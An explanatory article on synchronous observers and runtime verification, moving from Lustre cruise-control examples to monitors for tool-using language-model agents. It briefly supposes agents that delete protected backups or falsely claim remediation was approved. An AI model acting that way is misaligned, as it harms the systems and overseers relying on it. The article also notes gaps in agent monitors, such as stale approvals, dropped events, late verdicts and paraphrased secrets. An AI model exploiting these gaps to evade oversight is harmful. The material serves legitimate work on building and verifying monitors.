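# Runtime monitoring of AI systems with synchronous observers

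## What is a synchronous observer, and why run one beside an AI system?

A synchronous observer is a small program that runs in lockstep with another program, reads that program's inputs and outputs at every step, and raises an alarm when they break a stated rule. For a car's cruise control, the rule might be that the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below six metres. For a language model that repairs servers, it might be that no repair goes ahead without approval. The method comes from embedded control software. Rushby (2014), in *The Versatile Synchronous Observer*, says it appeals to engineers there because they understand it readily. It is like adding a runtime check to a program, and they write the check in the same language as the system. Researchers now try the method, or looser versions of it, on systems whose decisions come from a trained model. People can often write down what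 the system around such a model must never do, even though nobody can write down in full what the model will do.

### Ticks, streams and the synchrony hypothesis

Embedded controllers are reactive systems, which *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) defines as systems that continuously interact with a physical environment that cannot wait for them. A flight controller is one example, because the aircraft keeps moving while the software calculates. It cannot collect all its data before it starts, as a program that sorts a list does, or make the aircraft wait, as an operating system can make a user wait.

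Lustre, the language that Halbwachs and colleagues designed for such systems, divides time into discrete steps called ticks. At each tick, the program reads its inputs and produces its outputs, and every variable has one value. The sequence of a variable's values is a stream (a "flow" in the original paper). A program's streams up to a given tick together form its trace, the record of the execution so far.

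*Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car-following example. Two simulated vehicles travel along a straight road at 20 metres per second, 26 metres apart, and each tick represents half a second. From tick 6 the lead vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so its speed stream drops by 4 metres per second at every tick until the vehicle stops. The follower's cruise control computes an acceleration from the gap and the two speeds. Alongside it, an observer for the six-metre rule reads the gap stream and compares the current gap with six metres at each tick.

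Ticks need not match any physical unit of time. Halbwachs and colleagues treat a program's basic clock as the finest grain of time at which it can distinguish external events, so two events within one tick are simultaneous for the program. If real time matters, the designer can add an input signal that turns true every millisecond and count its occurrences like those of any other input.

Some microseconds pass between reading the gap and issuing the acceleration. Under the synchrony hypothesis, the programmer may ignore this delay and treat a step as instantaneous, with its inputs and outputs belonging to the same moment, as long as the step finishes before the next input arrives. Engineers can check this assumption for a given program and machine. Halbwachs and colleagues point to compiled code in which a single step contains no loop, so engineers can bound its running time quite accurately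 and compare the bound with the rate at which inputs arrive. Observers add little to the running time. The slowest of the eight that Kenwright and colleagues measured took 206.5 nanoseconds per tick on a 2020 laptop, about 0.02% of a one-millisecond control period.

Synchronous execution makes a program deterministic. Several parts can run in parallel and still give the same outputs for the same inputs, because no part can read another's state partway through a step. The controller and its observer read the same values at the same tick, and the observer raises any alarm in that tick.

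This way of programming was adopted where failures do the most harm. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, 2003) lists projects that used Scade, the commercial tool built on Lustre, including the nuclear protection system of new French power plants, part of the flight control software of the Airbus A340-600 and the track control system of the Hong Kong subway. Scade's compiler has since been qualified under an aviation software standard, and *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) gives this as the reason it is used in avionics and nuclear plants.

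Benveniste and colleagues also distinguish two ways of deciding when a tick occurs. In a sample-driven system, a clock triggers each tick, whether or not anything has changed. In an event-driven system, a tick requires at least one input event. The cruise control is sample-driven. Most monitors for language-model agents are event-driven, which affects what they can detect.

### Testing, proof, and checking while the system runs

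An engineer who wants assurance that the gap stays above six metres has several options. One is to test the program by checking its outputs on a finite set of chosen inputs. Proof before deployment can cover more cases. A model checker, for example, examines every execution that a model of the system allows. However, somebody must supply the model, and the number of states to examine is often enormous. The result also applies only to the model, and the implementation may behave slightly differently.

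Runtime verification checks an actual execution of a system. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, such as "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". It may do so online, while the system runs, or offline, on a recording. A synchronous observer is one kind of monitor. Monitoring is mathematically easier than model checking, because a monitor checks whether a single trace is in the set the property permits, while a model checker must check every trace the system could produce.

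Sánchez and Schneider (2019) describe runtime monitoring as gaining applicability by sacrificing completeness. A monitor gives no information about executions that have not occurred, and unless it can intervene, it finds a violation only after the violation has happened. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification itself to detection and treat intervention as an addition built on it. A monitor that can block or change inputs or outputs so that the property holds is an enforcer. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) extends observers in this way, placing the enforcer between a program and its environment.

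Neither the detecting nor the enforcing kind requires access to the program's internals. Leucker and Schallhart recommend runtime verification for black boxes, such as library code that comes without its source and with only a vague description of its behaviour. A trained neural network presents a similar difficulty. Its developers may have all its weights, along with training data and test scores, and still have no usable specification, meaning a statement of the correct output for each input that is precise enough to prove the network against. A monitor can still check the six-metre rule, because the rule concerns only the gap and not how the controller arrived at its command.

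Agents are also difficult to test because a model may answer each isolated test question well and still, at step 40 of a task, delete the backup that step 12 was meant to protect. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a mapping study of 262 papers on evaluation, assurance and monitoring, concludes that validation has to address whole trajectories in context, because acceptable behaviour depends on how decisions unfold over many steps and under changing conditions. As a literature survey, the study provides better evidence for the problem than for any particular solution, and runtime monitoring is one item on its research agenda.

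Observers have mostly been used for proof. They arose alongside a model checker for Lustre, and Kenwright and colleagues remark that people rarely explore their use at run time, although an observer is an executable program and can run unchanged beside the deployed system. Running one beside a live system is therefore a newer and less tested practice than the age of the idea suggests.

Observers are used mainly to check safety properties, which are rules stating that something bad never happens. One example is "the gap never falls below six metres". If the gap does fall below six metres, it does so at an identifiable tick, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation. The other broad kind of rule is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, for instance that the follower eventually drives on after an emergency stop. No finite trace can refute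 this rule, because a car that has stood still for an hour might still move off in the next minute. Adding a deadline to the restart, say thirty seconds, makes the rule a safety property, because any violation is definite once the deadline expires.

### A learned controller and an agent that calls tools

In the example of Kenwright and colleagues, a readable line of arithmetic computes the follower's acceleration. Suppose an engineer replaces that line with a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. Every half second, the network receives the gap and the two speeds and returns an acceleration. The loop and its ticks stay the same, and the observer for the six-metre rule needs no changes because it never used the formula. But no one can read the formula and reason from it any more. The network is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written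 specification, in a system that is otherwise as regular as any embedded controller.

A language-model agent is less regular. It is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and carries them out by calling tools. Software around the model sends it a text containing the task and the history so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. A tool call might read a log file, restart a service or send a message. The software runs the function, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software ends the session.

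Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, uses the example of an agent of this kind that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint to which the system can return, applies a remediation and sends a report to someone outside. One sensible rule is that remediation requires an approval and a recent checkpoint. To check this, the monitor has to follow the tool calls and their results, since any damage comes from the tool. Checking the model's prose is not enough, because the model may write that the remediation has been approved when no one has approved it. Ferrando insists that such a statement is not evidence of approval.

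### What lockstep checking takes for granted

An observer that runs in lockstep with a system depends on three conditions:

- the facts that the rule mentions are visible as streams;
- all parties agree on what counts as a step;
- the monitor answers before the step takes effect.

The cruise control meets these conditions almost by construction. The gap is a variable in the program, and the compiler joins the controller and observer into one program with one sequence of ticks. The observer computes its alarm in the same tick as the acceleration command, so the designer can make the software check the alarm before releasing the command.

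Learned components can make it hard for an observer to see the values it needs to check. A network that drives from camera images may have no variable for the distance to the car ahead, or only its own estimate of it. If that estimate is too high, the observer will report no violation even when the car is too close. Rules for agents often depend on what a text means, such as whether a report contains a secret or a command deletes data. Another program must first turn the text into a yes or a no, and if that program is a trained classifier, the observer's verdict is only as reliable as the classifier.

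Asynchronous tool calls, in which the agent goes on reasoning or makes further calls before the result arrives, disturb the other two conditions. Suppose an agent starts a checkpoint and requests the remediation before hearing back. Whether the checkpoint was complete when the remediation began then depends on whose record of the order one trusts. Benveniste and colleagues met a similar problem when they translated synchronous programs for networks whose connections share no clock. A receiving component could not tell whether a message was late or had never been sent until the designers added explicit signals for presence and absence. Ferrando's framework takes events in the order they reach the monitor and does not model clock synchronisation. Ferrando also states that a verdict that comes after the software has dispatched a call may prompt an escalation or a repair but cannot prevent the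 call's effect.

For these reasons, most monitors for language-model agents are event-driven relatives of the synchronous observer rather than Lustre programs compiled together with the system. Ferrando's AgenticRV is a Python framework that passes events from an agent to whatever monitors the user has registered. In its main experiment, the temporal monitor, which checks order and recency, takes one step for each tool call that the software holds for a decision and one for each call that completes successfully. While the software holds a call, the agent and monitor are close to lockstep, with the attempted call serving as the tick. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns an agent's messages and tool arguments into typed events, labelled with categories of personal data and the purposes of using them, and checks the sequence against duties under the European data protection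 regulation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks event streams offline, from recorded runs, so its results show how many attacks a monitor would have flagged but not how many it would have stopped.

An event-driven monitor takes a step only when an event occurs, so rules that seem to be about time actually count steps. Ferrando's experiment requires an approval within the last six monitor steps before a remediation. If the agent is idle overnight, the count does not advance, and yesterday's approval is still as recent under the rule as when it was given. Dropping events from the monitor's view also makes an approval seem more recent, because the diagnostic calls that followed it no longer count as steps. Ferrando acknowledges that measuring freshness in physical time would require a monitor that reads timestamps. The cruise-control observer avoids this problem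 because its clock advances every half second, whether or not the cars move.

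## How does an observer check a property at every step?

The observer for the six-metre rule compares two numbers at each tick and needs no memory. A rule that permits a deletion only after a recent approval is harder to check, because the observer must still have a record of the approval when the deletion comes. Logicians write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators such as "always", "once" and "since". *Synchronous Observers and the Verification of Reactive Systems* (Halbwachs, Lagnier and Raymond, 1994) instead has an engineer write the rule as a program, in the same language as the system. Pouzet's lecture slides, *Verification of Synchronous Programs* (2020), cite that paper for the claim that Lustre needs no added temporal logic, since a Lustre program can express any temporal safety property.

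The reasons for using observers are mostly practical. Halbwachs and Raymond, in *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, point out that engineers can run an observer on examples to see whether it expresses the rule they had in mind. Users can also define their own temporal operators as nodes, which are Lustre's reusable functions, as Halbwachs (1993) notes in *Synchronous Programming of Reactive Systems*. He mentions a study of a nuclear plant's monitoring program in which a small set of these nodes expressed most of the critical properties.

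### Two machines in step

Both the system and its observer are Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a set of states and a starting state. At each tick it computes an output from its current state and its current input, and from the same two things it computes its next state. Write i(n), o(n) and s(n) for the program's input, output and state at tick n, and q(n) and v(n) for the observer's state and verdict:

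```
program:    o(n) = f(s(n), i(n))          s(n+1) = g(s(n), i(n))
observer:   v(n) = h(q(n), i(n), o(n))    q(n+1) = k(q(n), i(n), o(n))
```

The parallel composition of the two is again a Mealy machine. Its state is the pair (s, q), its input is i, and its output is the pair (o, v). Within a tick, the program's output has to come first, because the observer reads it. The verdict v appears nowhere in f or g, so the program produces the same outputs whether or not an observer is attached. (An enforcer gives up exactly this property.)

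Pouzet (2019) contrasts Mealy machines with Moore machines, whose output depends on the state alone. An observer built as a Moore machine would have to store a violation in its state before reporting it, so its alarm would come one tick late. That delay may mean that a deletion is recorded rather than stopped.

Halbwachs and Raymond present observers as a special case of a general verification technique, which combines a program with an automaton that recognises bad behaviour. In a synchronous language, the ordinary way of running two components in parallel constructs this combined machine, which elsewhere requires a separate tool.

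### How Lustre remembers

Lustre's arithmetic and logical operators use only values from the current tick. To use earlier values, programmers need two other operators, `pre` and `->`. The expression `pre(x)` is the value of x at the previous tick and is undefined at the first tick. The expression `x -> y` equals x at the first tick and y at every later one, so programmers use it to supply the missing first value. If x takes the values 5, 7, 7, 2, then `pre(x)` takes the values undefined, 5, 7, 7, and `0 -> pre(x)` takes the values 0, 5, 7, 7.

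Halbwachs and Raymond explain that each `pre` needs one stored variable, and that the arrows need one bit to tell the first tick from the rest. Nothing else carries over from one tick to the next, so counting the occurrences of `pre` in an observer's text shows how much memory it needs.

With these operators, two standard operators of temporal logic become single equations that refer to their own previous value:

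```
once_a    = a -> a or pre(once_a);
a_since_b = b -> b or (a and pre(a_since_b));
```

The stream `once_a` is true if `a` is true now or `once_a` was true one tick ago, so it becomes true at the first `a` and stays true. The stream `a_since_b` is true if `b` has occurred and `a` has held at every tick after the latest `b`. If `b` is an approval and `a` means "no error reported", an error makes the stream false until the next approval. Each equation stores one bit, however long the system runs. The observer does not search its history, because that bit holds all the past information needed to check the rule.

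The names of such operators are not fully standardised. Halbwachs's "since" node has a weaker meaning, requiring only that one event has occurred at least once after another. He uses it for the rule that an alarm must follow any critical situation before a deadline. Lustre can refer only to the present and the past, so he restates the rule in terms of the past, requiring that whenever the deadline arrives, either no critical situation has ever occurred or an alarm has occurred since the last one.

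### A deletion that needs a recent approval

Take the rule that a deletion may go ahead only if an approval came at most three ticks ago. Remembering that an approval once occurred is not enough here, because the observer also needs to know how old it is. A counter called `age` holds this number:

```
node RecentApproval(approval, deletion: bool) returns (alarm: bool);
var age: int; bad: bool;
let
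  age   = if approval then 0
          else (4 -> if pre(age) < 4 then pre(age) + 1 else 4);
  bad   = deletion and age > 3;
  alarm = bad -> bad or pre(alarm);
tel
```

An approval sets `age` to 0. At each tick without an approval, `age` goes up by one, to a maximum of 4. It starts at 4 so that the observer treats a deletion that was never approved like one approved too long ago. If it started at 0, the observer would accept unapproved deletions in the first few ticks. The last equation applies the "once" equation to `bad`, so the alarm stays on after the first violation.

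Suppose an approval arrives at tick 1 and the system deletes something at tick 3 and again at tick 6.

| Tick | Approval | Deletion | Age | Bad | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | 4 | no | off |
| 1 | yes | no | 0 | no | off |
| 2 | no | no | 1 | no | off |
| 3 | no | yes | 2 | no | off |
| 4 | no | no | 3 | no | off |
| 5 | no | no | 4 | no | off |
| 6 | no | yes | 4 | yes | on |
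| 7 | no | no | 4 | no | on |

The deletion at tick 3 passes because the approval is two ticks old. The deletion at tick 6 fails because the approval is then five ticks old. The counter stopped at 4, since every age above three leads to the same verdict. Stopping the counter keeps the memory constant. With five possible values of `age` and two of `alarm`, the observer has to distinguish at most ten situations. At tick 7 there is no new violation, and only the latch still shows the earlier one.

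An engineer who writes the rule as a program has to decide some things that the English sentence leaves open. If an approval and a deletion fall in the same tick, `age` is 0 and the deletion passes, even if the approval came slightly later in physical time. An engineer who wants the approval to come strictly earlier has to test the counter's previous value instead. The observer also lets one approval cover any number of deletions within three ticks. If each approval should allow only one deletion, the observer also has to record whether a deletion has already used it.

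The programmer also chooses the unit of measurement. Halbwachs remarks that "stop within 10 seconds" and "stop within 100 metres" are the same kind of requirement in a synchronous language, because both count occurrences of an event. To measure the age of an approval in seconds, the programmer lets the counter advance only on a once-a-second input. A 1991 paper by Halbwachs and colleagues gives a similar programming example, a watchdog that loads a delay into a register when it receives a "set" command, counts down, and raises an alarm if no "reset" has arrived by zero. A later version in the same paper takes its time unit as an input.

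Observers can be wrong. Pouzet's slides contain an observer for a train controller, with the rule that the train is never late for just one tick. The code is supposed to use whether the train was late one tick ago and two ticks ago, but by mistake both variables hold the value from one tick ago. The observer would report a violation only if that value were both true and false, so it can never report one. Running it on a train that obeys the rule would not expose the mistake, because no violation is expected. The observer has to be tested on a trace that breaks the rule, such as the one in the table above, which breaks it at tick 6.

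### Assumptions about the environment

Few systems satisfy their rules in every environment. For example, a clean-up program might start a backup when it receives an approval and delete the old files in the tick in which the backup tool reports that it has finished. This program satisfies the approval rule only if backups take at most three ticks. Halbwachs and Raymond express such a condition as a second observer, which reads the same streams and outputs a value called `realistic`. The observer for the rule outputs `correct`. The engineer has to show that for every sequence of inputs, either `correct` is true at every tick or `realistic` is false at some tick.

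In their example, a system must raise an alarm after each danger and before the next deadline. A system that needs a tick to react cannot guarantee this if the deadline can come at any moment, so they assume that a deadline never comes too soon after a danger. Their code for this assumption checks the two ticks before the deadline but not the tick of the deadline itself. It therefore allows a danger and a deadline in the same tick, and a system that responds one tick later still breaks the rule.

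Combining the two outputs takes care, as Rushby shows with short traces. Suppose the assumption fails at step 4, holds again at step 5, and the property fails at step 5. Under the obvious formula, "at every step, if the assumption holds then the property holds", step 5 counts as a system failure. But engineers usually do not care what a system does after its environment has violated the assumption. Temporal logic can express this, but Rushby doubts that readers will easily see why the correct formula is correct. Observers can handle it by latching the assumption, so that once it is false it stays false. The property observer then raises its alarm only if the property fails while the latch is still true. If the assumption first fails in the same step as the property, the observer raises the alarm if it reads the latch's old value, but not if it reads the new one.

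Often nobody knows all the assumptions beforehand, so Rushby starts with an empty assumption observer and uses a model checker to try to prove the property. If the proof fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which suggests a missing assumption. The engineer adds it and tries again. For the clean-up program, the first counterexample might have the backup tool report completion at tick 0, before any approval. Ruling this out would leave a counterexample in which the backup takes four ticks. Once that is also ruled out, the proof succeeds.

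Rushby applied this method to a self-checking pair, two identical controllers that receive the same data and shut down if their results differ. One easily overlooked assumption he found is that a faulty distributor won't send the controllers two different wrong values that happen to produce the same result. Comparing the results would not reveal such a fault. A simulation would probably miss it, because someone would first have to think of the fault and then choose a calculation that gives the same result for two different inputs.

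### One observer for proof, testing and operation

Lesar, the model checker built for Lustre, explores the reachable states of the program combined with its two observers. It discards every path on which `realistic` has become false and looks for an input that makes `correct` false in one of the remaining states. The version Halbwachs described in 1993 could explore about a million states one by one in less than an hour. A second engine in the same tool worked on whole sets of states at once, represented as logical formulas, and each engine was faster on some problems. Because Lustre's equations make all dependencies explicit, Lesar can also leave out the parts of the program that don't affect the property.

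Lesar's basic method ignores the numerical part of a program and assumes that a test such as `age > 3` could be true or false at any tick. A proof that succeeds under this simplification also holds for the real program, but a failed proof is inconclusive. Halbwachs and Raymond illustrate this with a train that counts as early when it is more than ten beacons ahead of the clock and as late when it is more than ten behind. Lesar's basic search includes cases where the train is both early and late, which is arithmetically impossible. Later extensions rule out some of these cases by reasoning about linear inequalities.

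An engineer can get round the problem in the deletion example by replacing the counter with three stored bits:

```
p1    = false -> pre(approval);
p2    = false -> pre(p1);
p3    = false -> pre(p2);
fresh = approval or p1 or p2 or p3;
```

The rule is then that `deletion` implies `fresh`, with no numbers in it. This works well for three ticks and badly for three thousand.

Kind 2, a newer model checker for Lustre, includes numeric values in its analysis. It translates the equations into formulas about integers and reals and passes them to a solver that supports arithmetic. One of its methods, k-induction, checks that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k consecutive steps, it also holds at the next. For example, k-induction can prove that `age` always lies between 0 and 4. The value is 0 or 4 at tick 0, and if it is in range at one tick, the equation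 for `age` keeps it in range at the next, so k = 1 is enough to prove the claim for every tick.

Pouzet runs Lesar and Kind 2 on one file, which contains two versions of an on-off switch and an observer that checks whether their outputs agree. Lesar finds that the outputs can disagree after two ticks, if someone presses "on" at the first and both "on" and "off" at the second. Under the assumption that nobody presses both at once, Lesar reports that the property is true, and Kind 2 confirms it in 0.164 seconds. The example is tiny, so the time is a poor guide to industrial programs, but it shows that the observer doesn't need rewriting for a different checker. An engineer could use the same method to compare the counter and three-bit versions of the approval rule.

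The same observers can be used for testing when proof is impossible. Halbwachs and Raymond describe Lurette, a tool that only needs to run the system step by step and does not inspect its internals. At each tick, Lurette turns the assumption observer into a constraint on the next input, picks a random input that satisfies it, and runs the system on that input. The property observer then checks whether the test has passed so far. Lurette has to choose inputs during the run because a realistic input often depends on what the system has just done. For example, if a controller sets an acceleration, the next position must follow from it. Halbwachs and Raymond recommend this kind of testing for programs with parts that nobody can describe formally, and the work required does not grow with the system's internal complexity.

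A compiler translates the observer into a routine that the running software calls once per tick. *Formal Verification, Theory, Techniques and Tools*, a page by Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory that maintains Lesar, mentions that engineers can keep observers in the finished implementation for redundancy and self-testing. Assumption observers are worth keeping too. If the backup in the clean-up example is still running at tick 5, four ticks after the approval, the assumption's alarm goes off then, before the late deletion at tick 6 sets off the property's alarm. The engineers learn that the proof no longer covers what is happening and that the backup, not the clean-up program, caused the trouble.

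Pouzet's file uses Lustre's `assert` statement to state assumptions, but an assumption that somebody wants to watch at run time should be changed to an ordinary output. Halbwachs and colleagues intended assertions primarily as hints to the compiler, which may use them to simplify the program it generates. An assertion that is false in operation raises no alarm, and the simplified code may no longer do what the source text describes. Halbwachs adds that the proof holds only as long as the synchrony hypothesis does.

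### Observers as filters

In the cases so far, the observer checks a system that somebody else has written. Rushby also uses observers to build the model of the system, because recognising a desired behaviour is usually much easier than generating it. For example, to model two numbers that always lie on a circle, he would let both take any value at each step, have an observer raise a flag when they leave the circle, and tell the model checker to consider only the cases without a flag. He has described aircraft with rough rules of this kind, such as that the altitude does not fall while the nose points up. This method generates many behaviours that are then discarded, which takes a lot of computation if the checker visits states one by one. A checker that works with formulas treats the observer as one more constraint.

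The same technique lets an engineer reason about a function without defining it. In one of Rushby's examples, a counter starts at 0 and an unknown function f computes each new value from the old one. An observer enforces the axiom that f(x) is never less than x, and the model checker proves that the counter never becomes negative. When Rushby weakens the axiom to let f(x) be up to 375 less than x, the checker finds a counterexample in which f(0) is −1.

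For test generation, the observer recognises a useful test and the model checker searches for a run that satisfies it. Rushby's example is the gear-shifting logic of a car. The first tests covered all the transitions, but the gear input made jumps such as 2 to 4 to 1. An observer that allowed changes of at most one gear gave smoother tests, but they stayed in the same gear for long stretches. After Rushby also required the gear to change at every step, the tool produced a single test of 51 steps that covered all the transitions.

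### Languages built for monitoring

Lustre is a language for writing controllers, and its observers are a second use of it. Other languages keep its streams and equations but serve only to describe monitors, for systems that may themselves be in any language. D’Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *LOLA*, present one for synchronous systems such as circuits and embedded controllers, which works both during operation and on recordings. In LOLA's notation, the counter from the deletion example is a single equation:

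```
age = ite(approval, 0, min(age[-1, 4] + 1, 4))
```

Here `ite` means "if, then, else", and `age[-1, 4]` is the value of `age` one tick ago, or 4 if there was no earlier tick. This notation combines the functions of `pre` and `->`. D'Angelo and colleagues use output streams for statistics as well as verdicts, so the same monitor could count the deletions or compute the average age of the approvals. The language also drew interest in aviation, where Schirmer (2016) wrote a thesis on it, *Runtime Monitoring with Lola*, in cooperation with the unmanned-aircraft department of the German Aerospace Center.

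NASA's Copilot belongs to the same family. Its users write stream equations in the programming language Haskell, and Copilot translates them into C code that needs a fixed amount of memory and time per tick, which suits small flight computers. The Copilot expression `[False] ++ x` delays the stream `x` by a tick by putting one value in front of it, as `false -> pre(x)` does in Lustre. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have used Copilot to monitor test flights of drones. Both languages assume a common tick, but later languages in the family drop this assumption to handle events that arrive at irregular times.

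Unlike Lustre, LOLA lets equations refer to later ticks. For example, `deletion[1, false]` is the value of `deletion` at the next tick, so the monitor cannot evaluate it yet. The algorithm in *LOLA* evaluates as much of an expression as the present values allow, stores the rest, and completes it when the missing value arrives. A rule that depends on the next tick therefore cannot have a verdict at the current one. For a class of specifications that can be recognised from the form of their equations, the amount stored stays bounded however long the system runs.

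## Which properties can an observer decide, and how soon?

An observer can decide whether a deletion had a recent approval as soon as the deletion happens. For many other rules, it has to wait. If every repair needs a report, an observer that sees a repair at tick 10 and no report at tick 11 can't yet decide whether the rule was broken, because the report may still arrive at tick 12. This wait has a known limit for some rules and never ends for others, so it helps to find out which applies before building a monitor.

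### Bad and good prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of executions it allows. A program that stops counts as repeating its last state for ever. With u for a finite trace, β for an infinite continuation and u·β for the two joined together, their definitions are:

```
P is a safety property if every execution that violates P
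    begins with some u such that u·β violates P for every β.

P is a liveness property if for every u
    there is some β such that u·β satisfies P.
```

The trace u in the definition of safety is a bad prefix, meaning that the execution breaks the rule whatever happens next. A good prefix is a finite trace after which every continuation satisfies the rule.

"Always p" has bad prefixes but no good ones. One tick without p refutes it, but no finite number of ticks with p can confirm it. "Eventually p" is the opposite, since the first tick with p confirms it and no finite run can refute it, because p could still occur later.

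No finite trace can establish whether an execution satisfies or violates the rule "every request is eventually answered". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows this with two continuations that are possible after any finite trace. The execution violates the rule if only requests follow forever, and satisfies it if only answers follow. A monitor for this rule therefore never reaches a verdict, and its output is the same for an agent that has ignored forty requests as for one that has received none.

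| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | yes | no |
| Eventually p | no | yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | no | no |
| Every request is answered within three ticks | yes | no |
| p occurs within the first three ticks | yes | yes |

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an observer can sometimes check part of a rule even when it cannot check the whole. In the rule "the agent deletes nothing until an approval arrives, and an approval does arrive", the first half is a safety property, and an observer can catch every violation of it. No finite trace refutes the second half. The theorem does not help with the request rule, which is purely a liveness property. Its safety part allows every execution, so an observer would have nothing to check.

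### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

The standard logic for rules of this kind is linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, whose formulas describe infinite traces. A monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by giving each formula one of three values on a finite trace. In this version of the logic, called LTL3, the verdict after a trace u is:

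```
satisfied        if u·β satisfies the formula for every β
violated         if u·β violates the formula for every β
not yet known    otherwise
```

So "satisfied" means that u is a good prefix, and "violated" means that it is a bad one. Neither verdict can change later, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires this of every monitor.

The verdict "not yet known" covers some very different situations. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, splits it into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied", which could distinguish an agent with an open request from one with none. But the next event may reverse either of these verdicts.

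Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced a test for whether a rule is worth monitoring. They call a rule monitorable after a finite trace if some further finite sequence of events would produce a final verdict. This definition leaves open whether the condition must hold after every finite trace or only after some. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that most researchers require it after every trace, because the weaker condition guarantees nothing about the resulting monitor.

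An example adapted from Amjad and colleagues shows the difference. The rule is "a backup runs at the second tick, or approvals keep coming for ever". A verdict is possible at the start, because a backup at the second tick would satisfy the rule. If the second tick passes without a backup, the rule depends only on whether approvals keep coming for ever, so no verdict can follow and there is no reason to keep the monitor running. Bauer and his co-authors call such a trace an ugly prefix.

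A property can meet even the stricter condition for monitorability and still have violations that no monitor can detect. Aceto and colleagues discuss the rule "failure never occurs, and success is eventually reached". This rule meets the condition because a failure can always still happen and would produce the verdict "violated". But a system that hangs, neither failing nor succeeding, also breaks the rule, and no monitor can ever report it. A monitor can catch every violation of a property only if it is a safety property.

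### Deadlines and the end of a session

A deadline makes the request rule a safety property, as it did for the car's restart. If every request needs an answer within three ticks, a request followed by three ticks without an answer is a bad prefix. If a request comes at tick 2 and is still unanswered, the violation becomes certain only at tick 5, because an answer at that tick would still be in time. The observer decides each request within three ticks, but it can never declare the rule satisfied, because the rule also covers all future requests.

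The new rule is stricter, so a system that always answers after four ticks satisfies the original rule but breaks the new one. Somebody also has to choose the time limit, and a bad choice leads either to alarms about harmless delays or to alarms that come too late to be useful.

Agents offer another solution, because their sessions end. Under Alpern and Schneider's convention, a finished session repeats its last state for ever, so a session that ends with an open request has broken the rule. The software running the agent can send the monitor an end-of-session event, and the monitor can then check for open requests. This works only if the session has really ended. Amjad and colleagues warn against logics that treat every finite trace as complete, because in monitoring usually only the observation is finite and the system keeps running.

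### Rules that compare executions

An observer that reads only one trace cannot decide some other rules, however much memory it has, because they depend on what the system would have done with different inputs. Suppose an assistant has access to salary records, and the records must not influence what it tells the public. Security researchers call this requirement non-interference, meaning that changing the secret inputs must not change the public outputs. Say the record contains a salary of 50,000, someone asks whether the company is hiring, and the assistant replies "yes". That is fine if it would also have replied "yes" with a salary of 90,000 in the record. If it would have replied "no", the salary has influenced the answer. The observed trace is the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

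Non-interference is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce. Safety and liveness properties, like the others discussed so far, are conditions that each trace meets or fails by itself.

An observer can detect some violations only by comparing two runs, such as when a program's secrets affect its public outputs. For a deterministic program, an engineer can run two copies in lockstep with the same public inputs and different secrets, and have an observer compare their public outputs at every tick. Any difference proves a violation, but matching outputs don't rule one out for other secrets or other inputs. The comparison is harder to interpret for a language model that chooses its words partly at random, because two runs may differ by chance.

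An easier option is to monitor a substitute property, such as that the text of the secret never appears in an output. This is an ordinary safety property whose shortest bad prefixes end at the leak. But it is much weaker, since an assistant can satisfy it while paraphrasing the secret or letting the secret change its answer from "yes" to "no".

### Three obligations from one formula

An observer can check a single deadline with little more than a counter. Rules that put one time window inside another are harder to write by hand and to read. Engineers often write them in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), whose formulas combine yes-or-no tests on measured values, such as "the gap is at least six metres", with operators that carry a time interval. Kenwright and colleagues measure these intervals in whole ticks, and their compiler turns STL formulas into Lustre observers. It handles nested formulas,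 which earlier work on the same problem by Bellanger and colleagues excluded.

Their running example is "always in [2,4], eventually in [3,5], p". In one of their simulations, p means that a mass on a spring is within 0.05 of its target position, 0.3. The outer operator picks out ticks 2, 3 and 4. Starting from each of them, p has to occur three to five ticks later. The compiler therefore unrolls the formula into three obligations:

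- from tick 2, p must occur at some tick from 5 to 7;
- from tick 3, p must occur at some tick from 6 to 8;
- from tick 4, p must occur at some tick from 7 to 9.

The horizon is the sum of the upper bounds, 4 + 5 = 9, and every window has closed by then. In the simulation, the mass is at 0.247 at tick 6, just outside the tolerance, and at 0.297 at tick 7, where p holds. Tick 7 lies in all three windows, so this one occurrence of p meets all three obligations, and the observer reports "satisfied" two ticks before the horizon.

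Other traces take longer or fail:

| Ticks at which p is true | Window 5–7 | Window 6–8 | Window 7–9 | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | met at 7 | met at 7 | met at 7 | satisfied at 7 |
| 5 and 8 | met at 5 | met at 8 | met at 8 | satisfied at 8 |
| 6 and 9 | met at 6 | met at 6 | met at 9 | satisfied at 9 |
| 8 only | missed at 7 | met at 8 | met at 8 | violated at 7 |
| 6 only | met at 6 | met at 6 | missed at 9 | violated at 9 |

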